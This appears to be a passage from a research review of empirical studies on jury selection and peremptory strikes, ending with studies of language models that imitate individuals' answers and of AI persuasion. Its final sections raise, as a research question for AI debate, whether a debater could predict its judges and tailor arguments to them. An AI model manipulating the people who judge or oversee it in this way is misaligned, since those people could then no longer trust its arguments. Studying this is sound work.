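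Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010) explain in *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials* that if all jurors saw the evidence identically and required the same amount of proof, random changes in a jury's membership would never change the verdict. They add that finding verdicts that vary with membership would not prove prejudice, because two impartial people can disagree about whether the proof is strong enough. A lawyer choosing jurors can exploit either prejudice or impartial disagreement.

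Hoekstra and Street (2021), in *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates*, checked whether the draw was random in two large Florida counties. They calculated how many women to expect on each jury, given who was in the pool, and tested whether that number was related to features of the case, such as the defendant's age or the type of charge. Three of 48 tests were significant at the 10% level, when chance alone would produce about five. When they used the number of women who actually served, nine of 24 tests were significant, because by that stage the lawyers had made their strikes and the jury was no longer random.

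### Race, age and sex

The best-known results come from 785 felony trials between 2000 and 2010 in two Florida counties, Sarasota and Lake. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2012) used these trials to study age in *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes* and race in a companion study the same year. Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one Black member, even if that person did not serve on the jury.

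A member of the pool could affect the verdict without joining the jury. One explanation is that a prosecutor who strikes a Black member has one fewer strike to use on white members who favour the defence. Huey (2024), a thesis that used transcripts of jury selection to estimate how far each person leaned towards the defence, offers some support for this. The white jurors who were seated leaned further that way than the average white member of the pool. In Lake County, however, prosecutors struck Black members of the pool less often than white ones, even when the defendant was Black. Anwar and colleagues (2010) reproduced the main patterns in the Sarasota trials with a model in which people of the same race differ widely in how much evidence they need to convict. If that model is right, race is only a rough guide to how someone will vote.

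Age also made a difference. Juries convicted 79% of defendants when the pool's average age was above 50, compared with 68% when it was below 50. Lawyers behaved as if they expected this. In Lake County, prosecutors struck people who averaged 47.1 years old, the defence struck people who averaged 51.6, and those who served averaged 49.4.

The size of the age effect depends on the measure used. Anwar and colleagues also estimated that each extra year raises the conviction rate by about one percentage point. Older and younger pools differed by about five years on average, so this estimate would imply a gap of five points between them, not eleven. Even the eleven-point gap explains only about 1.5% of the variance in verdicts. For female defendants the pattern was reversed: older pools convicted 71% and younger pools 95%, but women were defendants in only about 60 of the trials.

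Hoekstra and Street studied 1,481 cases to see whether jurors favour defendants of their own sex. They took account of the order in which the court numbered potential jurors, because in a pool of 30 the first person had a 38% chance of serving and the last had a 2% chance. Across all charges, adding one juror of the defendant's sex to a six-person jury reduced the chance of conviction by about four percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. On drug charges, the reduction was 30 to 36 points, mainly because juries with more women were more lenient towards women.

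The drug result remained significant after a correction for testing six categories of crime, but its size is harder to believe. Only 16% of the defendants were women, so the estimate rests on a small number of women facing drug charges, and statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large.

Studies in other states also found that the draw matters. *Race, Gender, and Juries* (Flanagan, 2018) examined felony trials in North Carolina. Juries drawn from pools with more white men were more likely to convict Black men relative to white men, and juries drawn from pools with more Black men were more likely to acquit everyone, especially Black men. Each strike by the prosecution was associated with a rise of 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points in the conviction rate of Black defendants. But prosecutors decide how many strikes to use, so the number of strikes isn't random, and Arizona's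 abolition of strikes provides a better test of their effect.

In Harris County, Texas, residents of mostly white, high-income neighbourhoods are overrepresented on juries. In *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences*, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson found that juries with more of these residents were more likely to convict Black defendants and gave them longer sentences. They estimated that equal representation would halve the median sentence for Black defendants.

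### When the defence runs out of strikes

All these studies rely on traits found in court or other public records. A lawyer in the courtroom also sees who looks annoyed, who avoids eye contact and how people answer questions. Kostyshak and Sukhatme found a way to use this information without observing it themselves. A defence lawyer with a hostile pool will want to strike more people than one with a friendly pool, so running out of strikes suggests that the pool was hostile.

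The study compared defendants whose lawyers used every strike with defendants whose lawyers stopped one short. Lawyers who stopped one short chose not to remove another person, while those who used every strike may have wanted to remove more. Because the two groups differ by a single strike, their cases should otherwise be similar. The extra strike should help the first group, since the lawyer used it to replace a potential juror with one who seemed better. If juries still convict that group more often, the harm from drawing unfavorable jurors must have outweighed the help from the extra strike.

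The data cover 567 cases from one large Florida county between January 2015 and September 2017: 213 misdemeanours, 273 ordinary felonies and 81 felonies that could carry a life sentence. Of these cases, 511 ended in a jury verdict. The defence used all its strikes in 185 cases and all but one in 125. Because juries often convict on some charges and acquit on others, Kostyshak and Sukhatme measured the share of each defendant's charges that ended in conviction.

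That share was about 12 percentage points higher for defendants who had used every strike. In the simplest version of the analysis, it was about 40% instead of 28% for misdemeanours, and about 70% instead of 58% for ordinary felonies. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points.

For Black defendants, the gap was 18 to 20 points. For everyone else it was 4 to 7 points, which is not statistically significant. The difference between the two gaps is about 13 points, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so it is not significant either. Kostyshak and Sukhatme emphasise the result for Black defendants, but the effect could be the same for all defendants.

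The prosecution's strikes show no such pattern. If running out of strikes indicates a bad draw, prosecutors who ran out should have won fewer convictions than those who stopped one short, but the difference was between −1 and 2 points. One likely reason is that the limit rarely constrained them. Prosecutors used every strike in only 17% of cases, compared with 31% for the defence, and in ordinary felonies they most often finished with three left. The comparison also has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, the lack of a pattern for prosecutors makes the defence result less convincing.

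The result also weakens under some ways of counting verdicts. When Kostyshak and Sukhatme kept only cases in which a jury reached a verdict, the gap for all defendants depended on how they treated the 12% of cases with mixed verdicts:

| How the analysis counts a verdict | Gap (percentage points) | Significant at |
|---|---|---|
| Share of charges with a guilty verdict | 11 | 10% level |
| Guilty if convicted on any charge | 7 | Not significant |
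| Verdict on the first-listed charge, usually the most serious | 11 | 10% level |
| Mixed verdicts left out | 11 | 10% level |
| Mixed verdicts guilty only if they led to jail | 13 | 5% level |

Kostyshak and Sukhatme object to the second method because it treats any conviction as a complete defeat for the defendant. In one case, a jury acquitted a man of sexual battery and aggravated battery but convicted him of assault, and he served no additional time. Their objection is reasonable, and the estimates all point the same way, but the result is not firmly established because it is significant at the 5% level under only one of the five methods.

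### Could stronger evidence explain the gap?

Random assignment spreads good and bad pools evenly across strong and weak cases, but lawyers may still use their strikes differently in the two. If defence lawyers with weak cases strike more people, those who run out of strikes will lose more often, whatever jury they get.

Kostyshak and Sukhatme give a theoretical reason to doubt this. A lawyer deciding whether to use the last strike compares the worst person still on the jury with the next person in line. Strong evidence makes both more likely to convict, but the lawyer's choice depends only on which of them is worse. The argument fails if the case changes how jurors compare with one another. An accusation of violence, for instance, might make some people very hostile and leave others unmoved. The defence would then have more people worth striking and might also be more likely to lose. Violent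 offences other than murder were somewhat more common among defendants who had used every strike, at 49% compared with 38%.

They therefore also tried to measure the strength of each case. They read the sworn statements that police file after an arrest and recorded whether the evidence included photographs or video, incriminating items, forensic results, documents, a confession or a lesser admission. None of these differed significantly between the two groups at the 5% level. Forensic evidence was slightly less common in cases against defendants who had used every strike, which should have helped those defendants. The gap was 12 points for all defendants and 18 for Black defendants after they accounted for the evidence and type of charge.

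The records suggest that the pattern is not explained by bad lawyers who waste strikes and then lose. Lawyers who used every strike had attended slightly better-ranked law schools and faced less experienced prosecutors. When Kostyshak and Sukhatme looked only at public defenders, whom the state pays to represent people who cannot afford a lawyer, the gap was 16 to 21 points. With controls for evidence, charges, lawyers and the trial judge, it was 16 points, and 21 for Black defendants.

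These checks make case strength a less likely explanation, but the police statements describe the evidence at the time of arrest, so they cannot show how a witness came across at trial. Kostyshak and Sukhatme also tried to identify eyewitnesses, but the people reading the statements disagreed too often about who counted as one.

Another check compared defendants who stopped one strike short of the limit with those who stopped two short. If defendants with weaker cases use more strikes, conviction rates should rise with each extra strike. They were 5 to 7 points lower for defendants who stopped one short, a difference that could be due to chance. But this check can't rule out weak cases as the cause of a jump in convictions at the limit. Everyone who wanted more strikes than the rules allow ends up in the group that used them all, so the weakest cases could collect there and produce a jump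 even if the rise below the limit were too gradual to detect.

### What the lawyers saw

If the gap does come from the draw, lawyers must be able to read jurors to some extent. A lawyer who struck people at random would run out of strikes as often with a friendly pool as with a hostile one, so running out would not help predict the verdict. This is better evidence of skill than agreement among lawyers is, because it links their choices to real juries' verdicts.

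Lawyers also seem to respond to something about jurors that demographics don't capture. Kostyshak and Sukhatme added controls for each pool's racial makeup, share of women, average age, typical income and share of registered Democrats and Republicans. With these controls, the gap in convictions between defendants who had used every strike and those who had stopped one short stayed at 11 to 12 points, and at 19 to 20 for Black defendants. For Black defendants, an increase of one standard deviation in the pool's income or its share of Republicans also went with a rise of roughly 10 points in convictions, although the evidence for both was marginal.

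The controls describe the whole pool, which averaged about 42 people, but most of the six jurors come from near the front of the line. Some of what lawyers noticed could therefore be the age or race of the first dozen people. This probably doesn't explain much, because Hoekstra and Street got similar results whether or not they accounted for people's order in line. Lawyers more likely noticed what people said during voir dire, since attitudes also predicted votes better than background did in mock trials.

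The 12-point gap measures the effect of luck in the draw, not what a lawyer can gain by striking well. Kostyshak and Sukhatme argue that the full effect of luck is probably larger, because some lawyers who used every strike didn't want any more, and the defendants who stopped one short did not all have the best possible pools. Their argument is good if their average estimate is right, but with 310 cases in the main comparison, the estimate could also be too high by chance.

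A rough calculation shows how much juries would have to differ to produce such a gap. Suppose that defendants who used every strike had the half of pools that lawyers rated worse, and those who stopped one short had the better half. On a bell curve, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. If lawyers' ratings have a correlation of r with the pools' true leanings, the real difference is 1.6 × r standard deviations. A gap of 12 points then requires the chance of conviction to vary from one jury to another with a standard deviation of 12/(1.6 × r) points:

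| How well lawyers read jurors (r) | Standard deviation between juries needed for a 12-point gap |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38 points |
| 0.3 | 25 points |
| 0.5 | 15 points |
| 0.7 | 11 points |
| 1.0 | 7.5 points |

The largest possible standard deviation is 50 points, which would mean that verdicts depended only on the jury and not on the evidence. An r of 0.2 would therefore require juries to differ implausibly much. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a majority vote, that shared evidence accounts for half the variation in how people lean, and that each jury follows its members' average leaning. The standard deviation across random six-person juries would then be about 15 points, and lawyers would need an r of about 0.5. That is slightly better than the best questionnaires managed in mock trials, where people answered more frankly than they do in court. Lawyers may be that accurate, or real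 juries may differ more than this model assumes, but it is at least as likely that the true gap is smaller than 12 points.

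## Court records: what lawyers gain from questioning and striking jurors

Lawyers can question the people a court calls for jury duty and strike some of them, but they cannot control whom it calls. One side's gain from this is hard to measure because its opponent is doing the same thing. In theory, equally skilled lawyers with the same number of strikes leave a jury's average leaning unchanged.

### When both sides strike

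Diamond, Peery and colleagues (2009), in *Achieving Diversity on the Jury*, found a similar pattern in the racial make-up of real juries when they analysed jury selection in 277 civil trials. Lawyers' strikes were systematically related to race and ethnicity, but the two sides' strikes cancelled out and had no overall effect on who served. Jury size mattered much more. If a minority makes up 10% of the pool, a random jury of six has a 47% chance of including at least one person from that minority, and a jury of twelve has a 72% chance.

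Race is only a rough guide to jurors' leanings, so one side could still have gained by choosing better within each racial group. *The Use of Peremptory Challenges in Capital Murder Trials* (Baldus, Woodworth and colleagues, 2001) examined who served and what the juries decided in 317 Philadelphia murder trials from 1981 to 1997 in which the defendant could be sentenced to death.

Prosecutors struck 51% of the Black people they considered and 26% of everyone else. Defence lawyers' strike rate was 28 percentage points higher for non-Black people than for Black people. Each side removed over 1,000 more people from its disfavoured group than it would have by striking everyone at the same rate. Yet over the whole period, non-Black people lost only 65 places from the two sides' strikes combined.

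The two sides were less evenly matched over the groups each most wanted to remove, which were defined by a combination of race, age and sex. The last two columns of the table show how often no member of the group served in trials where at least one was available.

| Group | Main opponent | Strike rate | Average number in venire | Fall in group's share of places | None served | None served, estimate without strikes |
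|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young Black women | Prosecution | 63% | 2.6 | 30% | 67% | 51% |
| Young Black men | Prosecution | 61% | 1.6 | 36% | 78% | 65% |
| Older non-Black men | Defence | 65% | 3.6 | 18% | 48% | 40% |

Baldus and colleagues attribute the prosecution's greater success largely to the size of these groups, since the same number of strikes removes a larger share of a smaller group. But a small group can also be absent from a jury by chance, and even without strikes, most juries would have had no young Black men.

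Prosecutors did not always choose their targets well. They struck young Black women more often than any other group, but Baldus and colleagues found no sign that these women posed a significant threat to the prosecution's chances of a death sentence.

In trials where the prosecutor struck an above-median share of Black prospective jurors, the death-sentence rate was 10 percentage points higher, after adjusting for the seriousness of the crime. The rate was no lower in trials where the defence struck an above-median share of non-Black prospective jurors. This may be because a death sentence requires a unanimous jury, so the defence needs only one holdout.

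However, the contrast between the two sides depends on how one measures their efforts. Baldus and colleagues also classified trials by whether a side's strikes showed a statistically significant racial gap. On that measure, the death-sentence rate was 6 points higher when the prosecution's strikes had such a gap and 5 points lower when the defence's did, so the two sides were about equally effective. Lawyers also choose how much effort to put into strikes, and if prosecutors try harder in cases where they already expect a death sentence, some of the 10 points has nothing to do with the jury.

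### When one side is more skilled

If strikes cancel out when the two sides are evenly matched, any gain from them should be easier to see when one side is stronger. Lehmann and Smith (2013), in *Power to Bias?*, looked for such a gain in felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, the Bronx, Washington, D.C., and Maricopa County, Arizona. Among studies of court records, theirs is the closest to an AI debate in which one debater reads its judges better than the other.

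The analysis starts with a model of a jury with one seat. Candidates come up one at a time. A side can try to remove a candidate, but the trial judge may refuse, and then the candidate takes the seat. Lawyers who can question freely find grounds to remove more people and learn more about each person's leaning. Skilled lawyers benefit more from both.

To see the effect of removing candidates on its own, suppose half the pool is non-white, 60% of non-white candidates and 40% of white candidates lean towards the defence, and lawyers know only each candidate's race. The prosecution tries to remove every non-white candidate and succeeds 20% of the time. The defence tries to remove white candidates and, being more skilled, succeeds 40% of the time.

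The chance that the first candidate is non-white and survives is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The chance that the first candidate is white and survives is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. In the remaining 30% of cases, the process starts again with the next candidate. A non-white candidate therefore gets the seat 0.4/0.7 of the time, or 57%. The chance that the seated juror leans towards the defence is 0.571 × 0.6 + 0.429 × 0.4, or 51.4%, compared with 50% for someone drawn at random.

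The defence is twice as good at removing people, but it gains only 1.4 points because race is a weak clue to leaning. Better information helps it more. Suppose questioning reveals another clue, which 70% of defence-leaning people and 30% of prosecution-leaning people display, and only the defence notices it. The defence's best strategy is to keep everyone who displays the clue and oppose everyone else. In the model, a candidate whom neither side opposes takes the seat, and one whom both oppose is always removed. With the extra clue, the seated juror leans towards the defence 56.6% of the time.

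The chance that the juror is non-white falls to 36%. White candidates who show the clue are acceptable to both sides, so they always sit, while neither side wants non-white candidates who lack it. A skilled defence lawyer can therefore get a more favourable jury with fewer non-white jurors, even though non-white jurors are supposed to favour the defence. If some lawyers rely on race and others on better clues, the jury's racial make-up may not change.

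Lehmann and Smith tested the model with surveys of the people involved in each trial. Their main analysis covers 1,883 jurors in 256 trials. After the verdict, jurors reported which side they had favoured just before deliberating, from 1 (strongly the prosecution) to 7 (strongly the defence). Trial judges and jurors also rated the lawyers' skill. In 69% of trials, lawyers took a large part in the questioning or could use a special questionnaire, which Lehmann and Smith counted as having more freedom. Trial judges tend to have fixed habits about how much freedom they allow, and lawyers' freedom was not significantly related to the strength of the evidence or to the difference in skill between the opposing lawyers.

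Jurors leaned further towards the defence when lawyers had more freedom. This shift was about half a point, or 0.24 standard deviations, larger when the defence lawyer was the more skilled than when the prosecutor was. With more freedom, the chance that at least one juror voted not guilty on the most serious charge also rose by about 20 percentage points more when the defence was more skilled. The juries' racial make-up did not clearly change, although the margin of error does not rule out a difference of one juror in twelve. Lehmann and Smith conclude that, in at least some trials, skilled lawyers used their freedom to learn about individual jurors and did not rely only on race.

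The half-point difference is significant only at the 10% level, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.1 points. When Lehmann and Smith used only the trial judges' ratings of skill, they found a difference of 0.76 points between trials with a more skilled defence lawyer and trials with evenly matched lawyers, significant at the 5% level. But the data did not support another of the model's predictions, that more freedom helps the prosecution when the prosecutor is more skilled. Jurors in those trials also leaned slightly further towards the defence, by an amount that could be due to chance.

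Jury selection could account for a half-point difference if the more skilled lawyer's r were about 0.24 higher than the opponent's, such as 0.40 against 0.16. This estimate uses the earlier approximation and assumes that each side has six strikes among 24 people, that the two sides rely on unrelated clues, and that neither can read jurors at all without the extra freedom. But the whole shift in trials with a more skilled defence lawyer was about 0.8 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. For strikes alone to produce that shift, the defence's r would have to be 0.8 higher than the prosecution's, which is implausible.

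Something besides jury selection probably contributed. Lawyers who question jurors for longer may start to persuade them, and trial judges who allow longer questioning may favour the defence in other ways. Lehmann and Smith considered both possibilities. We cannot tell from the number of strikes whether lawyers were selecting jurors or persuading them, because either could lead lawyers to strike fewer people.

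The survey also has weaknesses. Jurors recalled their leaning only after the verdict, which may have affected their memory. They described what they thought after hearing the whole trial, so their answers partly reflect how well each lawyer argued. Jurors may also have rated the winning lawyer as more skilled because that lawyer won. To limit this problem, Lehmann and Smith left out each juror's own rating of the lawyers, but the remaining ratings came from other jurors in the same trial, who had usually voted for the same verdict.

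### Arizona abolishes peremptory strikes

On 1 January 2022, Arizona became the first American state to abolish peremptory strikes. Two appeal judges, Peter Swann and Paul McMurdie, had asked the state's Supreme Court to abolish them, arguing that the ban on striking jurors because of their race was not working. The change created a natural experiment, in which researchers can compare trials before and after an event they did not control.

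Halper and Kashner (2024), in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race*, studied criminal trials in Maricopa County, where more than 60% of Arizonans live. They inferred defendants' ethnicity from their surnames and measured the gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and non-Hispanic defendants who faced the same charges in the same year. They then took the change in this gap after Arizona abolished peremptory strikes and subtracted the change over the same period in New Mexico, which kept them. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that altered the gap equally in both states.

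Before abolition, Maricopa County juries convicted Hispanic defendants about 8 percentage points more often than other defendants. Afterwards, they convicted Hispanic defendants about 6 points less often than others. The gap in New Mexico stayed about the same. In Halper and Kashner's main estimate, abolition lowered the conviction rate of Hispanic defendants relative to others by 13 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 23. Other versions of the analysis gave 14 to 17 points. The gap narrowed most for the trial judges whose courtrooms had the widest gaps before abolition.

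If Hispanic defendants had expected fairer juries, more of those with weak defences might have gone to trial, which would have changed the mix of cases. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often Hispanic defendants pleaded guilty or went to trial, relative to other defendants. They also found no significant change in trials that a judge decides without a jury, where abolition should have had no effect. But there were so few of these trials that the margin of error is more than 40 points either way.

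The reversal of the gap is puzzling because, if strikes had simply made juries unfair to Hispanic defendants, ending them should only have closed the gap. Perhaps prosecutors had weaker evidence against the Hispanic defendants who went to trial, and strikes had been hiding that difference. Or the true change may be smaller than the estimate.

Halper and Kashner had no data on jurors. *Arizona’s Elimination of Peremptory Challenges*, by McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues, compares the people who served on juries in Maricopa County in 2019 and 2022. McMurdie is the judge who co-wrote the petition, so he had a stake in the result. On criminal juries, the number of Hispanic jurors rose by 15% and the number of people of colour by 6%. On civil juries, the number of people of colour rose by 15%, but the number of Hispanic jurors fell by 4%.

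Opponents of abolition had predicted more hung juries, more mistrials and slower jury selection. The county's figures give little sign of any of these in criminal trials:

| Maricopa County | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 27 of 409 (6.6%) | 13 of 195 (6.7%) |
| Criminal trials ending in a mistrial | 23 of 451 (5.1%) | 3 of 195 (1.5%) |
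| Charges decided by a jury that ended in conviction | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to select a jury, civil and criminal | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Prospective jurors needed for each juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The conviction rates cover only about 1,800 charges, so a fall of three points could easily be due to chance. A small overall change is also compatible with the large change in the ethnic gap. If 40% of defendants at trial were Hispanic, for example, a 3-point fall in the overall conviction rate and a 14-point change in the gap would mean that juries convicted Hispanic defendants about 11 points less often and other defendants about 3 points more often. Strikes can therefore make convictions more likely for one group of defendants and less likely for another while barely changing the overall rate.

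That swing is harder to reconcile with the modest change in who served. If Hispanic people held a fifth of the seats on criminal juries before abolition, a 15% rise would add only about a third of a juror to a jury of twelve, which is unlikely to have moved the gap by 13 points. Strikes may also have been removing non-Hispanic people who were sympathetic to Hispanic defendants, which figures on ethnicity would miss. Kostyshak and Sukhatme's Florida results make this plausible, because lawyers there seemed to respond to something that demographics did not capture. Alternatively, the 13-point estimate may be too high.

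Arizona made several other changes at about the same time. New rules required trial judges to give lawyers enough time to question jurors, encouraged written questionnaires about the case, and discouraged judges from coaxing doubtful jurors into saying they could be fair. By April 2022, 85% of the county's trial judges reported using such questionnaires. The state began paying many jurors more that September. The number of criminal jury trials also fell by more than half between 2019 and 2022, so the cases may have differed. McMurdie and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic and the other reforms may have affected their results. Comparing Arizona with New Mexico helps account for shocks that hit both states, but it cannot separate the effect of abolition from the effects of Arizona's other changes.

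Both sides also lost their strikes on the same day. Arizona's experience can therefore show how trials change when neither side has strikes, but not how much one side would gain from being the only one with strikes, or from using them much better than its opponent.

### The case for and against abolition

The main argument for abolishing peremptory strikes is that courts have failed to stop lawyers striking people because of their race. After the *Batson* ruling, the defence objected to strikes on this ground in 20 of the 167 Philadelphia capital cases that Baldus and colleagues checked. They found no objection that succeeded, although the racial gap in the prosecutor's strikes was statistically significant in 12 of the 20 cases. In Arizona, only seven such objections had ever succeeded on appeal. Britain abolished peremptory strikes in 1988 and Canada in 2019, partly because of concerns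 about discrimination.

Supporters of strikes can reply that the two sides' discrimination largely cancels out. That may reassure a defendant, but it doesn't help the people who lose the chance to serve because of their race. Philadelphia had more than 2,000 of them, even though the average jury looked much like the pool. How much the cancellation matters therefore depends partly on whether the aim is to protect the parties or prospective jurors.

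The American Society of Trial Consultants argues in its *ASTC Position Paper on the Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* (2022) that strikes are still needed because people often fail to recognise their own biases and trial judges rarely grant challenges for cause. The society's members earn money from jury selection, but the civil experiments on rehabilitation described earlier support its point about unrecognised bias.

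The society would rather give lawyers more time to ask about attitudes, so that they depend less on stereotypes. It cites research in which jurors were less than candid twice as often with a judge as with a lawyer. It also doubts that abolishing peremptory strikes makes juries more diverse, and instead suggests better lists of potential jurors, higher juror pay and twelve-person juries. Arizona's criminal juries became somewhat more diverse after abolition, but the decline in Hispanic jurors on its civil juries suggests that abolition does not guarantee more diversity.

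A less drastic reform is to make the ban on racial strikes easier to enforce. Washington State adopted a rule that presumes that certain common reasons for a strike are invalid. Its appeal courts overturned only one strike between 1995 and 2017 but have overturned at least eight since the rule took effect. Arizona considered a similar rule before choosing abolition. Critics feared it would let lawyers object successfully to almost any strike, while others expected lawyers to learn which reasons were still acceptable.

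Arizona's judges and lawyers disagree about the state's ban on peremptory challenges. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors’ perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system. Judges supported the ban largely because they thought it made jury selection more efficient, while trial lawyers regretted losing control over who served and thought trials had become less fair. The court's figures support the judges on efficiency, since each trial now needs fewer prospective jurors and selection takes about as long as before.

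Those figures are much less informative about fairness, because a biased juror may join eleven others in a wrong verdict without causing a hung jury or a mistrial. The lawyers' complaint is also weak evidence, because they would probably miss having control over the jury even if it had not helped their clients.

Lehmann and Smith think the debate pays too much attention to strikes and too little to differences in lawyers' skill. In their model, most removals are for cause, so a better lawyer keeps an advantage even without peremptory strikes. Arizona's new rules also give lawyers more information about jurors, which a skilled lawyer can use to argue for removing people for cause and to decide how to present the case to those who remain. Lehmann and Smith favour exploring a proposal for large courts to employ jury analysts whom both sides could consult.

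## Experiments with AI: predicting individuals and tailoring arguments to them

The algorithms that beat three jury consultants in Murthy and colleagues' experiment were first trained on 273 verdicts in the same case. An AI debater would seldom have that many past decisions on the question in dispute. But it would probably be a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, and that training might let it infer how someone with certain opinions would answer a new question. Researchers have tested this by having language models imitate real people. Others have measured how much more persuasive an AI system becomes when it has information about the person it is talking to.

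### Imitating one person's answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for money and completed the General Social Survey, a long-established survey of American attitudes. The researchers then gave a model information about one person, held back the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person would. They have since rerun the work with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

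| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guess the most common answer (base rate) | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic details added only about one percentage point to the base rate, which fits the weak results for background traits in mock trials. The interview and survey together added 13.5 points, two-thirds of the distance from the base rate to people's agreement with themselves. The resulting accuracy matched the 72.6% that a conventional algorithm achieved after learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. So a language model with enough information about a person can sometimes do without the case-specific data that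 Murthy and colleagues' algorithms needed. A smaller language model that had both the full record and training on other participants' answers did slightly better, at 75.2%.

Researchers often report such results as a share of people's own consistency, which makes them sound more impressive. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025) describes the original 2024 simulations as 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. By the same measure, always guessing the most common answer scores 75%, because its 59.3% accuracy is 75% of people's 79.5% self-consistency. Predictions can also be more accurate than people are consistent. Suppose people give their settled answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. If asked twice, they will give the same answer about 79% of the time, but someone who knew their settled views would predict each answer correctly 88%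 of the time.

On yes-or-no questions, the simulated and actual answers had a correlation of 0.76, after a standard adjustment for the information lost by reducing opinions to two options. In an evenly divided case, that would mean predicting 77% of votes correctly, well above the 65% that the best attitude questionnaires reached in mock trials. But most people already have views on the survey's subjects, such as politics, religion and family, whereas jurors have to respond to evidence they have never heard before. The survey participants had also just spent two hours talking about their lives.

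The simulations did much worse on the economic games, which were also new to the participants. Simulations based on demographic details predicted people's choices with an average error of 0.27. Adding the interview and survey did not reduce the error, which was then 0.29. When people played the games again, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21.

### Telling people apart

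A lawyer deciding whom to strike needs to know how the people in one venire differ. A model can score well on accuracy without predicting such differences, by giving typical answers. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict differences between people. They used Toubia and colleagues' dataset, which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared people's responses with those of their "digital twins", language models prompted with each person's earlier answers.

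Accuracy in this test measured how close the twin's answer was to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 83%.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random responses | 62.9% | 0.00 |

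Those earlier answers raised accuracy by only 1.4 points over a model with no information about the person. They raised the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.20 still explains only 4% of the variance and would correctly predict 56% of votes in an evenly divided case. The twins also varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. A lawyer who used them to rate a venire might therefore overlook unusual people, who are often the most worth striking.

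Peng and colleagues point out that an earlier study reported a much higher correlation because it compared answers across questions for each participant. Such a correlation can be high even if a model cannot tell people apart. If nearly everyone likes holidays and dislikes taxes, a model that gives the same two answers for everybody will match most people's answers.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in 12 behavioural experiments reconstructed from the Toubia dataset. It tested whether the twins could predict which people would respond more strongly than others in the same experimental condition. The best correlation was 0.26, the next best was about 0.17, and the other ten were below 0.1. In an experiment on how the wording of a choice affects decisions, the twins closely reproduced the average human effect but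 gave almost no information about who differed from it.

They then tried a more favourable test, a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them, where each person's party should be a useful clue. The best of six models reached an average correlation of 0.22, somewhat better than in most of the earlier experiments. Newer models reproduced group averages better than older ones from the same family, but they were not always better at distinguishing individuals. Longer descriptions of each person did not reliably help with the group averages either.

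Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) had much more success in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a large German household survey and tested them on 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. The highest correlation across people was 0.59, and the highest closeness score, from a different model, was 78.8%. These figures slightly overstate the twins' accuracy because they are the best results from 60 combinations of model and method. The survey covers subjects such as work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, and many of those answers can probably be predicted from one another. For instance, someone's job and household reveal a lot about how they spend a weekday.

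These results differ mainly because some answers are easier to infer from what a person has already said. Language models can predict settled opinions and facts about someone's life well when they have a detailed record of closely related answers, but they are poor at predicting reactions to an unfamiliar task. A verdict falls in between, since it depends partly on attitudes and partly on how the person responds to particular evidence. A debate judge's view on a question of value, such as who should get a scarce medical treatment, may be closer to a settled opinion and so easier to predict, provided the debater has a detailed record of the judge's other views.

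### Simulated jurors

Language models can also play jurors in a mock trial. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) introduces JuryBench, a collection of controversial criminal cases for testing simulated jurors with different profiles. The researchers varied the defendant's background and gave the jurors emotional statements from the defendant. As in research on human jurors, early impressions tended to persist, a statement could help or hurt the defendant, and jurors' ideology and sense of affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. The defendant's speech was the only testimony, and the jurors did not deliberate.

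The researchers suggest that lawyers could use such simulations to rehearse a case. Wang and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about using them to choose jurors, because a simulation can reproduce the average human response without predicting how any one person will respond. Rehearsing a case mainly requires an accurate average. So does market research, where companies already sell access to panels of simulated customers. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that one such company, Simile, raised $100 million in February 2026. A tool for choosing jurors would have to rank the individuals in a venire. Murthy and colleagues' algorithms did something close to that, but they learned from verdicts, which a language model given only a juror's questionnaire would not have.

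### Does personal information make AI more persuasive?

A debater that cannot influence who its judges are could still use predictions about them to tailor its argument. To measure how much tailoring helps, researchers need to compare an AI system that has personal information about the judges with the same system without it. Comparing a personalised AI with a human mixes the effect of tailoring with the model's general persuasiveness.

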